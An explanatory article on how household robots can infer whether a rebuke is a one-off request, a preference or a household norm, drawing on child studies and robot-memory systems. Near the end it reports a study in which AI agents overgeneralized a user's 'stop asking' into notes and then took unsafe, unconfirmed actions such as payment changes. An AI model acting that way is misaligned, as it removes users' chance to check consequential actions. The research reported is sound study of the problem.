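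Lifting a ban can leave the hearer with conflicting instructions. According to *Force and Choice*, a philosophical paper on imperatives, both Portner and Kaufmann think that giving permission changes the conversation in the same way as giving an order. On this view, if someone lifts a ban on vacuuming by saying "Go on, vacuum", the hearer's to-do list contains both vacuuming and not vacuuming. Portner suggested that two conflicting items leave the hearer free to choose, but he accepts that people hear a plain sequence of conflicting imperatives as inconsistent. A robot should therefore delete a ban when its speaker lifts it, so that it doesn't have to reconcile the ban with the permission later.

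Other languages offer limited help. Kaufmann mentions Fox, Takelma and Cheyenne, three languages of North America in which linguists have argued that commands for now and commands for later take different forms, but that difference concerns when to act, not how long a ban lasts. Slavic languages have verb forms that separate a single completed act from an ongoing or habitual one, which is close to the distinction the robot needs. But in Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian, prohibitions such as "don't eat that apple" normally allow only the second kind of verb, with exceptions such as "don't forget the keys", so the verb form usually can't tell the robot whether a ban is one-off or general.

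### "We don't do that here"

If the father had said "We don't do that here", the robot would have had more evidence of a norm. "We" suggests that the rule applies to other people too. The present tense describes a habit, which suggests that the rule lasts beyond this occasion. Since he would be reporting what a group does, he probably couldn't waive the rule alone. "Here" hints at where the rule holds.

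*Young children conform more to norms than to preferences* (Li, Britvan and Tomasello, 2021) tested how much such wording matters to 104 children aged about three and a half. Each child helped set up a pretend tea party and first said which snack, cup, plate or tea they wanted. Then a person on a video call endorsed a less appealing option, such as vegetables instead of a donut. Half the time the person framed it as a norm ("For tea parties at Duke, we always use this kind of snack") and half the time as a preference ("For my tea party today, I feel like using this snack").

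Children gave up their own choice for the endorsed one in 28% of the norm trials and about 19% of the preference trials. The difference was statistically significant, though most children kept their own choice in both conditions. The speaker's age (adult or six-year-old) made no significant difference, but Li and colleagues warn that their sample may have been too small to detect one. The two sentences also differed in four ways ("we" or "I", "always" or "today", the university or "my tea party", a kind of snack or this snack), so the experiment can't show which of these differences mattered.

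Other studies change only the pronoun. In English, "you" can mean the hearer or people in general, as in "you win some, you lose some". *Learning the rules of the game* (Orvell, Elli and colleagues, 2022) found that 146 children aged four to nine more often judged an action to be the right one when the speaker described it with a generic "you" or "we" than with "I". They also picked the speaker who used generic language as the one who follows the rules. The effect was stronger when the children heard the generic version first and did not vary significantly with age.

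Salvador, Orvell and colleagues (2022), in *How Spanish speakers express norms using generic person markers*, measured how often adults use generic wording. They asked Spanish speakers questions such as how they celebrate a birthday, after prompting them to think about either what people should do or what they like. In the study with more natural questions, which had about 400 participants, people used generic wording in roughly 55% of answers about norms and 38% of answers about preferences, and the first person in about 29% and 49%, respectively.

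Those rates make generic wording fairly weak evidence of a norm. If a robot is undecided between a norm and a preference, hearing a generic form would raise the probability of a norm from 0.5 to 55 ÷ (55 + 38), or 0.59. Hearing "I" would lower it to 0.37. The rates come from people answering a question and could well differ for rebukes, but a robot that treated every "you don't do that" as a norm would often be wrong.

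Listeners, however, give generic wording more weight than that. In a second experiment, about 300 people read about unfamiliar behaviour that one speaker described with "I" and another with a generic form, then chose which was the correct way to do things. They chose the speaker who used "se", a Spanish form that refers to nobody in particular, 78% of the time. They chose the formal "you" 61% of the time, and the informal "you" only 55%, which is not reliably better than guessing. The English sentence "You don't touch the piano" has the same weakness, because "you" could mean everybody or only the robot.

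A speaker can also present a personal wish as a norm without meaning to deceive. In *Young children's creation and transmission of social norms* (2014), groups of three five-year-olds made up rules for a game and then taught them to newcomers in more generic and objective language than they had used among themselves, so the new rules sounded established. Bryn Mawr College's *How do subtle shifts in perspective shape the way we make sense*, a summary of this line of research, adds that generic "you" makes arguments more persuasive, which gives people a reason to use it for their own opinions. A father who says "You don't fold shirts like that" may only be expressing his own taste.

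"We" also needs care because it can refer to different sets of people depending on the situation, as Vasil, Capoot and Tomasello (2024) note in *Effects of group entitativity on young English-speaking children's interpretation of inclusive We*. "We don't go in there" might cover the family, the children, the staff or everyone, and it may not include the robot.

### Evidence from outside the sentence

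Most rebukes contain no "we" and no generic "you", so the robot has to look at who objects, why, and how others react.

Agreement is probably the most useful sign. If the mother, the brother and a neighbour all object to reading other people's letters, one person's taste is an unlikely explanation. But people can share a taste. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* gives the example of a hot day at the beach, when many people eat ice cream and many stand in line for it, but only the queueing is a norm. One clue is that queues look much the same everywhere, while people eat ice cream in all sorts of ways. Another is that people queue even though they would all rather order straight away. Neither clue works well for bans, because there is usually nothing to see when people obey a ban. The robot should also be wary of counting how many people agree when one person has persuaded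 the rest of the family.

The speaker's role matters too. A bus driver who says "no eating" is more likely than a passenger to be passing on a rule. But people with authority also have personal tastes and can impose them. Li and colleagues point out that a child may not know whether Mom wants a clean room because everyone expects one or because she likes it that way. A robot that belongs to Mom has the same problem.

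Harm to others also suggests a norm. If someone takes another person's ice cream instead of buying one, the victim's loss suggests a broken prohibition even to an onlooker who knows nothing about local customs. But some norms forbid harmless acts, and some requests that prevent harm apply to only one person. Keeping a hat on in church hurts nobody, yet Hart's father was teaching his son a norm. A man who says "don't put grapefruit in my juice" because it interacts with his medicine has a serious reason, but his wife can still have grapefruit.

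Repetition mostly helps show whether a request is one-off or lasting. If the father complains about his shirts three weeks running, he isn't making a one-off request, but he could complain thirty times without his preference becoming a norm. Repetition can also mislead about duration. Someone who happens to have a call every time the robot vacuums will repeat a one-off request, and the robot may conclude that he hates vacuuming.

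Bystanders' reactions can show whether a rebuke reflects a shared norm when the speaker leaves this unclear. If the brother winces as the robot picks up the envelope, he evidently knows the rule too. The robot learns less from silence. Olson and Forbus (2021), in *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings*, imagine a child visiting a steakhouse where another child throws peanut shells on the floor and no adult reacts. The newcomer can conclude that throwing shells isn't forbidden, but can't tell whether it is optional or expected. Bystanders may also keep quiet because they assume that the person in charge will deal with it. What a group approves of can also differ from what it does. When Turner and colleagues presented three-year-olds with this conflict, the children followed what the group did.

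### Weighing what several people say

Olson and Forbus built a system that learns norms from plain English sentences. It stores each norm's behaviour, context, acceptability and frequency in separate slots, so it can record cheating as both wrong and common. "You should not eat on the bus" fills the acceptability slot, while "People never eat on the bus" fills the frequency slot.

The system sorts acceptability into three values. "Should", "must" and bare commands such as "Sit in church" make a behaviour obligatory, "can" and "may" make it optional, and "should not", "cannot" and "do not" make it impermissible. For each sentence, the system assigns a weight of 0.9 to one value and leaves 0.1 uncommitted, because no speaker is completely reliable. It then combines the sentences with Dempster's rule, a method for pooling evidence. For sentences like these, the result is almost the same as starting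 each value at 1, multiplying it by 0.1 for every sentence that doesn't support it, and scaling the results to add up to 1.

In the researchers' example, an agent hears five things about eating on the bus. The driver says it may. One friend says it shouldn't, and another says "Do not eat on the bus." A stranger says it should, and a sign says it can. The calculation is:

optional (driver, sign): 0.1³ = 0.001

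impermissible (two friends): 0.1³ = 0.001

obligatory (stranger): 0.1⁴ = 0.0001

After scaling, "optional" and "impermissible" tie at about 0.48 each. Most people would favor "optional", because the driver and the sign speak for the bus company, while the friends may just dislike the smell of chips. If the system gave the friends and the stranger a weight of 0.3 instead of 0.9, each of their sentences would multiply the rival values by 0.7 instead of 0.1, and "optional" would come out at about 0.97. Because the weight is fixed, the system ignores the speaker's role, and one friend saying the same thing twice counts as much as two friends agreeing.

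The system found a norm in all 100 sentences that stated one and wrongly found one in 4 of 135 that didn't. It then answered all 94 questions about what it had learned. But every command in the training set stated a norm, so the test couldn't show whether the system would recognize a preference. The system doesn't record whose rule it is, and the only context it looks for is a place, so "Don't vacuum now" would presumably become a general ban on vacuuming. A single sentence is also enough to pass its threshold for belief, so the father's remark about his shirts could become a norm. The system might also record "We never do that here" as a fact about frequency, with no ban attached.

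### Separate memories for people and places

Robots that keep notes about their users can separate the possible readings of a rebuke by storing them in different places. *CarryOn* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot assistant with two long-term memories. One holds a profile of each user, with preferences, habits and photographs of that person's belongings. The other holds a record of the objects in each place. When somebody makes a request, a planning model uses that person's profile and the record of the place.

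CarryOn instructs its planner to save lasting preferences in the profile and keep temporary instructions in the current conversation. When a task ends, a second process rereads the dialogue and saves anything lasting that the planner missed. If a user changes or withdraws a preference, CarryOn replaces or removes the entry. Dialogue updates only the profiles. The robot updates its records of places when it sees something new, such as a carrot no longer being under its lid.

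This design handles the father's first two rebukes well. It discards "Don't vacuum now" when the conversation ends, and it saves "Don't fold my shirts like that" to his profile but not his wife's. Keeping preferences separate in this way worked in most cases when the researchers stored profiles for two users. The design relies on the planner to judge correctly which requests are temporary, and "don't vacuum" without the "now" could be either temporary or lasting.

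The system has no suitable place to store "Don't read her letters." It isn't a fact about objects in a room, so the system would presumably store it in the father's profile. But the planner applies the profile of whoever is asking, so if the brother tells the robot to read him his sister's letter, it will check the brother's preferences and find nothing against it.

A third store, for the rules of a household, would fix this, provided that the robot also knows when to clear each store. *In-Context Learning for Robots* (2026), a survey, makes the general point that different lessons need different reset rules. On an assembly line, for example, replacing a tool can make the robot's estimates of force out of date while leaving the order of assembly as it was. The same thinking suggests these rules at home:

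| Kind of demand | Where to store it | What should clear it |
|---|---|---|
| One-off request | With the current task | The occasion ending, or the speaker cancelling it |
| Standing preference | In the person's profile | That person changing their mind or moving out |
| Norm | With the household or place | The household giving it up |
| Owner's rule | With the household, and each owner's permissions in that owner's profile | The household giving it up; a permission lifts it only for that owner's things |

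### What each mistake costs

If the robot stores the father's taste in shirts as a norm, it will fold everyone's shirts his way. His wife may put up with it because she assumes the robot came like that. The robot may also ignore the father when he changes his mind, because one person can't cancel a norm. And it might pass the rule on by telling a small child "we always fold shirts this way", the wording that made children more likely to conform in the tea-party experiment. "Your dad likes his shirts this way" would be accurate and leave the child free to fold other shirts differently.

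Mistaking a norm for a personal preference can do more damage than the reverse. Suppose the robot stores "don't read her letters" as the father's preference, and he moves out. Clearing his profile is right for the shirts, but it also deletes the only rule protecting his daughter's letters. She never spoke to the robot about the rule and may not find out that it is gone. If the robot then reads one of her letters to someone, the disclosure can't be undone.

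Mixing up requests and preferences usually does less harm. The father has to repeat himself every laundry day, or the carpet gets dirty until somebody asks why.

So the robot should consider how bad each mistake would be, as well as which interpretation is likelier. If reading a letter wrongly is 20 times as bad as asking permission unnecessarily, it should ask whenever the chance that a norm applies is more than 1 in 21, or about 5%. For shirts, where the two mistakes are about equally bad, it can go with the likelier interpretation. When it does ask the speaker, it can find out how long the request lasts with "Just for now?" and whether it covers other people's things with "Only yours?" Few people would mind answering either question. For the letters, it would be better to ask the daughter.

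## Rules of thumb for scope, and where robots go wrong with each

A robot can't ask "Just for now?" or "Only yours?" after every rebuke, so it needs a default for how broadly to apply an objection. The table compares six rules of thumb for this. In each row, the robot has put a glass of water beside a laptop, near the edge of a table. The person has said "Not there," except in the third row, where they said "No drinks by my laptop."

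| Rule of thumb | What the robot does next | Typical mistake | How it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat nothing but the exact case | Avoids that spot with that glass | Under-generalizes | The person objects again, to a mug or to a spot two centimetres away |
| Extend to similar scenes | Avoids the spot whenever the table looks much the same | Goes by appearance and misses the reason | It avoids the spot after the laptop has gone, or returns to it after someone changes the tablecloth |
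| Take the stated words as the widest reading | Keeps drinks away from that person's laptop and nothing else | Under-generalizes if the words only named the nearest example | Coffee turns up beside a tablet |
| Widen to the inferred purpose | Keeps liquids away from all electronics | Over-generalizes if it guesses the wrong purpose | Detours and refusals, which people seldom report |
| Keep several rules and weigh them | Picks the spot that the likeliest rules allow | Clings to an old rule, or never had the right one | It makes the same mistake several times without hesitating |
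| Ask | Says "Is it the laptop or the edge?" | Asks too often, or trusts a careless answer | People's answers get shorter, then they tell it to stop |

### Repeating the exact case

Many robot arms in 2026 run on a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. Developers often freeze the network after training, because retraining it for every new setting takes more data and another release. A rebuke can change what the robot does in the current attempt, but it doesn't change a frozen network, so the robot won't retain the correction for the next attempt unless another part of the system records it.

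*What Can One Sentence Fix?* tests the simplest kind of record. A person watches a failed attempt and writes a sentence such as "Move down more in 1 to 2 seconds." A language model converts the sentence into a small extra movement, which the robot adds at the same moment in later attempts. After the researchers moved the base of a real arm, the arm picked up and placed familiar objects in only 10 of 30 attempts. With one sentence for each failing run of ten, it succeeded in all 30. With an unfamiliar object, it improved from 2 of 30 to 24 of 30.

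In a simulated task that involved putting a mug in a microwave, the robot arm failed in 9 of 50 attempts. When the researchers replayed one correction in all 50, it fixed five of the failures but made eight of the 41 successes fail. Even repeating a correction exactly can over-generalize it, because no two attempts are quite alike and the correction doesn't include the condition that made it necessary.

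*OopsieRecover* (Bahety, Peri and colleagues, 2026) supplies that condition without retraining the network. When the arm goes wrong, a person takes over, finishes the movement properly and describes the problem, for instance that the mug hit the coffee machine. A model that handles images and text then writes a short program containing a gate and a cost. The gate defines when the correction applies, such as while the arm is placing the mug. The cost measures how bad a movement is, such as how close the mug comes to the machine. The system checks the program against every correction of the same type. From then on, the frozen network proposes several movements, and the robot carries out the one with the lowest cost.

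With five to eight corrections per task, this robot got 61.0% of the way through real-world tasks on average, compared with 35.1% for the next-best method. The corrections also carried over to new objects and scenes. However, the system tends to over-generalize because it sets its alarm threshold at the lowest cost recorded just before any takeover, so that it would have caught them all. If someone took over when a mug tilted by 25, 20 and 8 degrees, the robot will treat 8 degrees as a problem, although the person may just have been nervous.

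### Going by resemblance

A robot that remembers verdicts has to decide how alike two scenes must be before an old verdict counts. Zhang and colleagues, who built CRAFT, compared two kinds of memory in simulated table-top scenes where the robot chose which object to move or where to put it. With the first, the robot acted only if it found a stored case within a set distance. With the second, the three most similar cases voted, however distant they were. When every scene was new, the robot with the first memory got 6.2 of every 100 jobs wrong but did nothing in almost half of its jobs. With the second, it got 15.1 of every 100 wrong and did nothing in about a fifth.

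Adjusting the distance reduces one error but increases the other. The underlying problem remains, because two pictures can match in everything except the thing that mattered. If the person was worried about the laptop and someone slides it to the middle of the table, the old spot is now fine, though most of the picture is the same. A new tablecloth changes most of the picture but doesn't change which spots are fine. Comparing pictures works best where the same scene recurs, as in a kitchen where the same mugs go on the same shelf every evening.

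### Stated words or inferred purpose

When a person says more than "Not there", the robot can also use the words to judge how far the rule extends. Two systems from earlier sections differ on whether to widen a stated rule. Tan and colleagues' ownership-learning robot may narrow the rule but never widens it. When told "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", FLEX, the system in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, also keeps coffee away from phones.

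Tan and colleagues justify their choice with Grice's maxims, arguing that a speaker who wanted a wider rule than "Don't touch my stuff!" would have stated one. By the same argument, FLEX should not generalize beyond the laptop, since the speaker could have said "electronics".

The argument depends on what the speaker was trying to do. Someone who says "my stuff" is choosing a category for future cases, and has every reason to choose one that is wide enough. Someone who says "my laptop" as a cup tips over is pointing out the thing in danger, so the fact that they didn't mention phones means very little. The robot should treat "my stuff" as the outer limit of a rule and "my laptop" as an example of what a rule covers.

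Several signs help a robot tell whether the object named in a rebuke sets the limit of the rule or is only an example. A rule stated calmly in advance is more likely to set a limit than a shout in the middle of an accident. General nouns ("laptops", "my things") suggest a limit more than a phrase that picks out one object. The robot can also look at what else was in danger. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.7 to "all electronics" and 0.3 to "only the laptop". If the laptop was the only device on the table, a person would have named it under either rule, so the probabilities stay the same. If a phone lay just as close to the cup, a person who cared about both might still have mentioned only the laptop, perhaps 40% of the time, while a person who cared only about the laptop always would. The probability of "all electronics" then falls to 0.28 ÷ (0.28 + 0.30), or 0.48.

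It also matters which part of the rule the robot widens. Coffee ruins phones and laptops for the same reason, whoever owns them, so it makes sense to extend a rule about one to the other. But Tan wanted only those particular blocks left alone, and the next person may be happy for the robot to throw theirs away. When an objection rests on one person's wishes, the robot could therefore extend the rule to other kinds of object, but only those with the same owner.

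The consequences of a mistake support the same conclusion. A robot that wrongly keeps coffee away from phones takes a slightly longer path. If it wrongly extended "Don't touch my stuff!" to everybody's belongings, it could hardly tidy a room. The FLEX researchers concede that widening a rule still works badly when the reason is personal, as with the person who wants space for a mouse. FLEX could probably avoid some of those errors by checking a stated rule against earlier permissions, as the ownership robot does. If the person has often let the robot put water beside a phone, the robot has a good reason not to widen the rule.

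### Storing the lesson in words

A robot can also save a correction as a sentence and look it up later. *Distilling and Retrieving Generalizable Knowledge for Robot Manipulation via Language Corrections* (Zha, Cui and colleagues, 2023) describes DROC, a system that does this with GPT-4. In the paper's example, a one-armed robot has to put scissors in a closed drawer and starts by picking up the scissors. The person says, "You should open the drawer first."

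DROC first has the language model decide whether a correction is about the plan or about a movement. Here the plan is wrong, so the model writes a new one and stores the general lesson that the robot can hold only one thing at a time. If the gripper then misses the handle and the person says "Move a little bit to the right", the model adjusts the grip and stores the corrected position under that task. For a new task, DROC looks up lessons from tasks with a similar meaning. When a lesson is about a grip, it also compares pictures, because a drawer with a long handle and a drawer with a knob need different grips even though the instruction is the same.

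Zha and colleagues compared DROC with a version that looked up old plans and kept no general lessons. On new tasks that depended on a user's preferences, DROC needed 0.5 corrections on average and the simpler version needed 1. On tasks that depended on common sense, such as putting the same types of clothing together, DROC needed none and the simpler version averaged 1.5. Each task had three trials, and the researchers designed the tasks so that an earlier lesson would apply. The results show that lessons stated in words can transfer, but they are little evidence of how often the robot would apply a lesson where it didn't belong.

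Some of the stored lessons also go out of date quickly. DROC learned "White shelf is full" while putting away a book, then used it when putting away a DVD. The inference was right at the time, but the lesson stops being true as soon as somebody takes a few books down.

### Weighing several rules at once

CRAFT, which Zhang and colleagues released in November 2026, combines most of these rules of thumb. It keeps three ways of predicting whether a person will accept an action:

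- Explicit rules. The robot has its list of about 1,800 rules per site, with a probability for each.
- Memory. The three most similar past cases vote.
- An open learner. This is a simple statistical model that looks for any facts about a scene that go with a yes or a no, in case the right rule isn't on the list.

After every verdict, the robot uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of the rules on its list, allowing for a 5% chance that the verdict or its own view of the scene is misleading. It multiplies the probability of each rule that predicted the verdict by 0.95 and that of every other rule by 0.05, then rescales them all. A single conflicting verdict therefore makes a rule less likely without eliminating it.

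If the robot already has a verdict on the same action in a nearly identical scene, it uses memory alone. Otherwise it mixes the three predictions, and each one's share depends on how well it has done so far. The starting shares are 0.6 for the rules, 0.2 for the open learner and 0.2 for memory. After each verdict, CRAFT multiplies a predictor's share by the probability that the predictor had given to that verdict. Suppose that the rules gave three verdicts probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, the open learner gave them 0.75 each, and memory had nothing useful to compare and gave them 0.5 each:

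rules: 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.389

open learner: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.084

memory: 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025

The robot divides each by the total, 0.498, to get shares of about 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. Suppose it is considering a new spot for a glass. The rules give the spot a 0.3 chance of being acceptable, the open learner gives it 1 and memory gives it 0.5. The combined chance is 0.78 × 0.3 + 0.17 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.5, or about 0.43.

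The robot takes the action with the highest combined chance and does nothing if that chance is below 0.5. Versions that can ask questions do so whenever the chance is between 0.25 and 0.75, up to three times per site. If the highest chance were 0.43, such a robot would ask, or leave the glass where it was if it had no questions left.

The main test used 150 simulated sites, each with its own hidden rule. At every site the robot did four practice jobs, in which it learned the verdict on every option, and then 36 scored jobs, in which it got a verdict only on what it did. An acceptable action scored 1, an unacceptable one scored −1, and doing nothing or failing to complete the movement scored 0. Each question subtracted 0.5. Zhang and colleagues removed the true rule's whole family from the robot's list of possible rules, so the list never included the right answer. In one set of tests every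 scene was new, and in the other about 62% of the jobs repeated an earlier scene. The table shows the average score per job, called utility, and the number of wrong actions per 100 jobs.

| Method | Utility, new scenes | Utility, repeated scenes | Wrong actions, new | Wrong actions, repeated | Questions per 36 jobs, new / repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory alone | 0.490 | 0.597 | 15.1 | 9.4 | none |
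| CRAFT | 0.564 | 0.650 | 12.4 | 6.9 | none |
| Memory alone, may ask | 0.532 | 0.651 | 13.0 | 7.1 | 2.79 / 2.15 |
| CRAFT, may ask | 0.583 | 0.681 | 11.1 | 5.2 | 1.65 / 1.31 |
| Knows the true rule | 0.864 | 0.853 | – | – | – |

Even a robot that knows the true rule scores less than 1, presumably because some jobs had no acceptable option. Without asking questions, CRAFT closes about a fifth of the gap between the memory-only robot and the robot that knows the true rule, in both new and repeated scenes. In repeated scenes, CRAFT without questions scored about the same as the memory-only robot with two questions per site.

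In a separate study on another 150 sites, most of the gain in new scenes came from the explicit rules. In repeated scenes, the weighted mixture alone scored 0.656, hardly better than memory alone at 0.653. Letting memory decide in nearly identical scenes raised the score to 0.699. Without that exception, a rule that had done well elsewhere could override a verdict the person had already given on the same scene.

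Better perception would have helped more than better weighing. A robot with only the rules and the open learner scored 0.551 when it relied on its own reading of the camera image and 0.682 when it was given the true facts about each new scene. This 0.131 gain was well above CRAFT's 0.074 lead over memory. That lead shrank to about 0.02 when the hidden rules had a form that the list couldn't express. These tests were all simulated, with program-generated rules and a simulated person who never gave a wrong verdict.

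### When the household changes its mind

The weighing that helps CRAFT ignore an odd verdict also makes it slow to detect a real change. In an early demonstration, a simulated robot arm had to put a bowl on a plate. For the first six jobs the hidden rule was to use the white plate. From the seventh job on it was to use the blue one, but the robot wasn't told. It had learned the white-plate rule after one question. After the change it put the bowl on the white plate three more times and never asked again, because its confidence had fallen only to about 0.84, above the range in which it asks. In the three remaining jobs it failed to find the bowl, so it got no verdict.

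A rough calculation with two rules shows why it was so slow. Suppose "use the blue plate" starts with 1% of the total probability, and several accepted white plates push it close to zero. Before each job, CRAFT redistributes 0.2% of the total probability in the starting proportions, so the blue rule always keeps at least about 0.002 × 0.01, or 0.00002. Each rejected white plate then multiplies the odds of blue against white by 0.95 ÷ 0.05, or 19. The white rule is still about 99.96% likely after one rejection, 99% after two and 87% after three. The blue rule becomes more likely only after the fourth.

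Zhang and colleagues then ran larger tests with a simulated humanoid that pushed blocks and cups across a table. Each method did 120 scored jobs over six sites, and at three of them the rule changed without warning. One test compared CRAFT with an agent that was built on the language model gpt-6.1-sol and kept examples and editable notes. The researchers later ran a version of DROC's stored constraints on the same sites. A second test, with new scenes, compared CRAFT with the memories from CarryOn, Wang and colleagues' robot assistant.

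| Test | Method | Jobs accepted, of 120 | Wrong actions attempted | Questions | Accepted after a rule change, of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | CRAFT | 96 | 13 | 6 | 21 |
| First | Agent with notes | 94 | 9 | 11 | 23 |
| First | DROC's constraints | 93 | 13 | 12 | 19 |
| Second | CRAFT | 96 | 12 | 7 | 17 |
| Second | CarryOn's memories | 90 | 9 | 17 | 22 |

Where the rule stayed the same, CRAFT had 56 of 60 jobs accepted, against 49 for CarryOn's memories. After a change, it had 17 of 30 accepted, against 22. The comparison isn't quite fair to CarryOn or DROC, which normally learn from what people say but here got only a yes or a no. CarryOn's version also hit a 60-second time limit nine times, and each counted as a failure. The five-job difference after a change could easily be luck, since only three sites changed, but the agent with notes also did slightly better than CRAFT there.

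The language models may have an advantage here because they reread recent events and can treat one surprising objection as a sign that things have changed, while CRAFT has to wait for its calculations to shift. Old memories seem to contribute less to CRAFT's errors. In the first test, only one of its wrong actions after a change came from trusting a remembered verdict.

Deleting old memories helps a little. Zhang and colleagues tried removing an earlier approval when the person rejects the same action in a scene with the same features. This raised the score after the rule changed from 0.351 to 0.378, but a robot that knew the new rule scored 0.883. Asking after every error didn't speed up recovery either, and a learner that gave more weight to recent verdicts missed its target. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reliable recovery from unannounced changes remains unsolved.

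People announce most changes at home, though, and a robot that understands speech can use what they say. In CarryOn's tests on a real arm, a user mentioned a sandwich preference, the researchers restarted the program, and the user then asked for a sandwich without repeating the preference. The robot chose all 24 steps correctly. After the user revised the preference in another conversation, it got 20 of 24 right. When the researchers swapped ingredients after the robot had memorized which lid each was under, it got 9 of 12 right. In one run, it remembered a carrot under a lid and found meat. It corrected its record and declined to serve the meat because the user was vegetarian. That was the right response, since finding meat in the pan is no reason to think the user's diet has changed.

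A robot may keep using old information even after a person clearly announces a change. *MemSyco-Bench* describes a user who asks for resources on Indian classical music. The agent finds suitable ones, but still connects them to the user's old interest in the rhythms of the Pacific Islands. When a person says "we use the blue plates now", a robot should therefore replace the old rule. If it stores both rules, it may apply both.

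### Failed movements and unacceptable actions

Sometimes a person objects to a robot's mistake, not to what it was trying to do. Suppose the robot tries to set a glass on a coaster, misses and knocks the glass over, and the person shouts "No!" If the robot takes this as an objection to using coasters, it will keep glasses off them from then on.

CRAFT guards against this by separately recording whether the movement worked, whether the action was acceptable and whether the whole task is complete. Each can be true, false or unknown. If the glass never reached the coaster, the acceptability of the coaster stays unknown and no rule loses any probability. The separation also matters when the movement succeeds. In the first test with the humanoid, CRAFT completed 108 of its 120 pushes, but only 96 met the hidden requirement. A robot that checked only whether the object had arrived would have counted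 12 unwanted actions as successes.

The safeguard does discard some evidence. If the person shouts "Not there!" as the glass is falling, they may also object to the destination, but CRAFT would learn nothing from the shout. A robot that can hear the words could do better, since "Careful!" is about the movement and "Not there!" is probably about the place.

Checking the movement also fails to catch misunderstandings. For *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, one researcher labelled the failures of two vision-language-action models across 90 simulated tasks. In about half of the failing instructions, the model had misread which object the person meant. For instance, when asked for the middle bowl, it took the one in the middle of the camera image instead of the one in the middle of the row. In roughly another quarter, it took the wrong object outright, such as a can instead of the milk. In 22–23%,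 it reached the right object but misjudged how far or how hard to move, and in the rest it stopped after the first step.

None of these failures calls for a new household rule. But when the arm takes the wrong bowl, it moves exactly as planned, so checking the movement won't reveal the mistake. The robot could then conclude from "Don't do that" that the person doesn't want that bowl moved.

A robot can learn from failed movements, as long as it keeps those lessons separate from what it has stored about the user's wishes. CarryOn uses them to revise its recovery routine, for example by lowering the gripper two centimetres and allowing three tries. When an operator took an object out of a real arm's gripper and put it down somewhere else, the network alone finished 3 of 20 jobs, compared with 9 with the basic recovery routine and 18 with the revised one. In a similar simulated test, completion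 rose from 13% for the network alone to 80% after two rounds of revision. CarryOn also blocks movements that are likely to hit something, which cut the share of simulated attempts with a safety violation from 52.6% to 6.1%. Neither the revisions nor the blocking changes what CarryOn has stored about the user's wishes.

### What a question costs

How often a robot should ask depends on the price of a question, which nobody in these studies measured. In the first humanoid test, Zhang and colleagues scored each method by its accepted jobs, minus the wrong actions it completed, minus a price c for each question:

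CRAFT: 96 − 12 − 6c = 84 − 6c

agent with notes: 94 − 8 − 11c = 86 − 11c

The two are equal when c is 0.4, meaning that a question is 0.4 times as bad as losing one accepted job. Below that, the agent that asked more was the better choice, and above it CRAFT was. How bad a question is depends on the person and the moment. A question that is welcome while somebody is cooking may be infuriating while they are on the phone. *PACT* (2026) gives its household robot a daily budget of questions. When the robot decides whether to ask, it considers how many it has already used, the time and a profile of the person's personality.

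The simulated questions were also unusually informative. Each one revealed the verdict on every available option, whereas most people would give a shorter answer, and that answer may be wrong.

Sometimes the robot can check a correction for itself. *Knowing When to Yield* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent in a text-only simulated household that has to accept a person's correction, reject it, check it or ask about it. In one case the person claims the saltshaker is in a particular cabinet, and the agent has no idea whether that is true. A wrong decision carries a penalty of 1, so accepting or rejecting outright has an expected penalty of 0.5. The penalty is 0.25 for asking and 0.10 for looking. The agent looks in the cabinet, finds a glass bottle and a plate, and rejects the claim.

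Asking costs more when people give poor answers. Suppose the person answers clearly 80% of the time, and 90% of those answers are right. If the agent gets no clear answer it has to guess, which costs 0.5 on average. If it follows a wrong answer, the formula also charges it 0.5 on average. The expected cost of asking becomes:

0.25 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.39

Cheng and colleagues also let the agent use common knowledge about where household objects usually are. It then did less checking and asking, and still judged almost 99% of the corrections properly. They couldn't establish that, for an agent with the same common knowledge, checking was better than asking. A robot can also only check facts, such as whether a laptop is open or a mug is empty, and not whether its owner minds. It makes sense to ask about the owner's wishes and check everything else.

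People eventually object to a robot that asks too many questions. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) tested what AI agents learn from such objections. The agents did small coding chores, such as deleting an out-of-date to-do file. The first time an agent asked for confirmation, the user pushed back with a remark like "you don't need to keep asking me". The agent finished the chore and wrote itself a note for future sessions. One note began, "Does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". Of the 599 notes the researchers rated, 93% were broader than what the user had said, by about two levels on a five-level scale.

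The agents then faced simulated tasks with much higher stakes, such as changing a payment setup, where a check or a question would have revealed a problem. Without any memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 took the unsafe action in under 1% of episodes. With their own notes, Sonnet did so in 66–81% of episodes and Opus in 35–58%. The notes affected everyday tasks about as much as coding tasks, although the earlier chores had all involved coding. Agents overgeneralized from other complaints too. After users described how uncritical feedback had harmed them, Opus 4.7 found false flaws in 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%.

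Keeping the original conversation instead of a note reduced unsafe actions but didn't eliminate them. On single-item tasks, notes led to 4 to 20 times as many unsafe actions as transcripts. When the agent worked through a batch of decisions that someone had already reviewed, transcripts were about as harmful as notes for some models. An agent can interpret a remark too broadly both when it writes the remark down and when it reads it later.

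When someone tells a household robot "stop asking me," it is probably safest for the robot to record the person's own words, the chore, and what was at stake. If the person said it about coasters, the robot can stop asking about coasters and still ask before it throws away an unopened letter.
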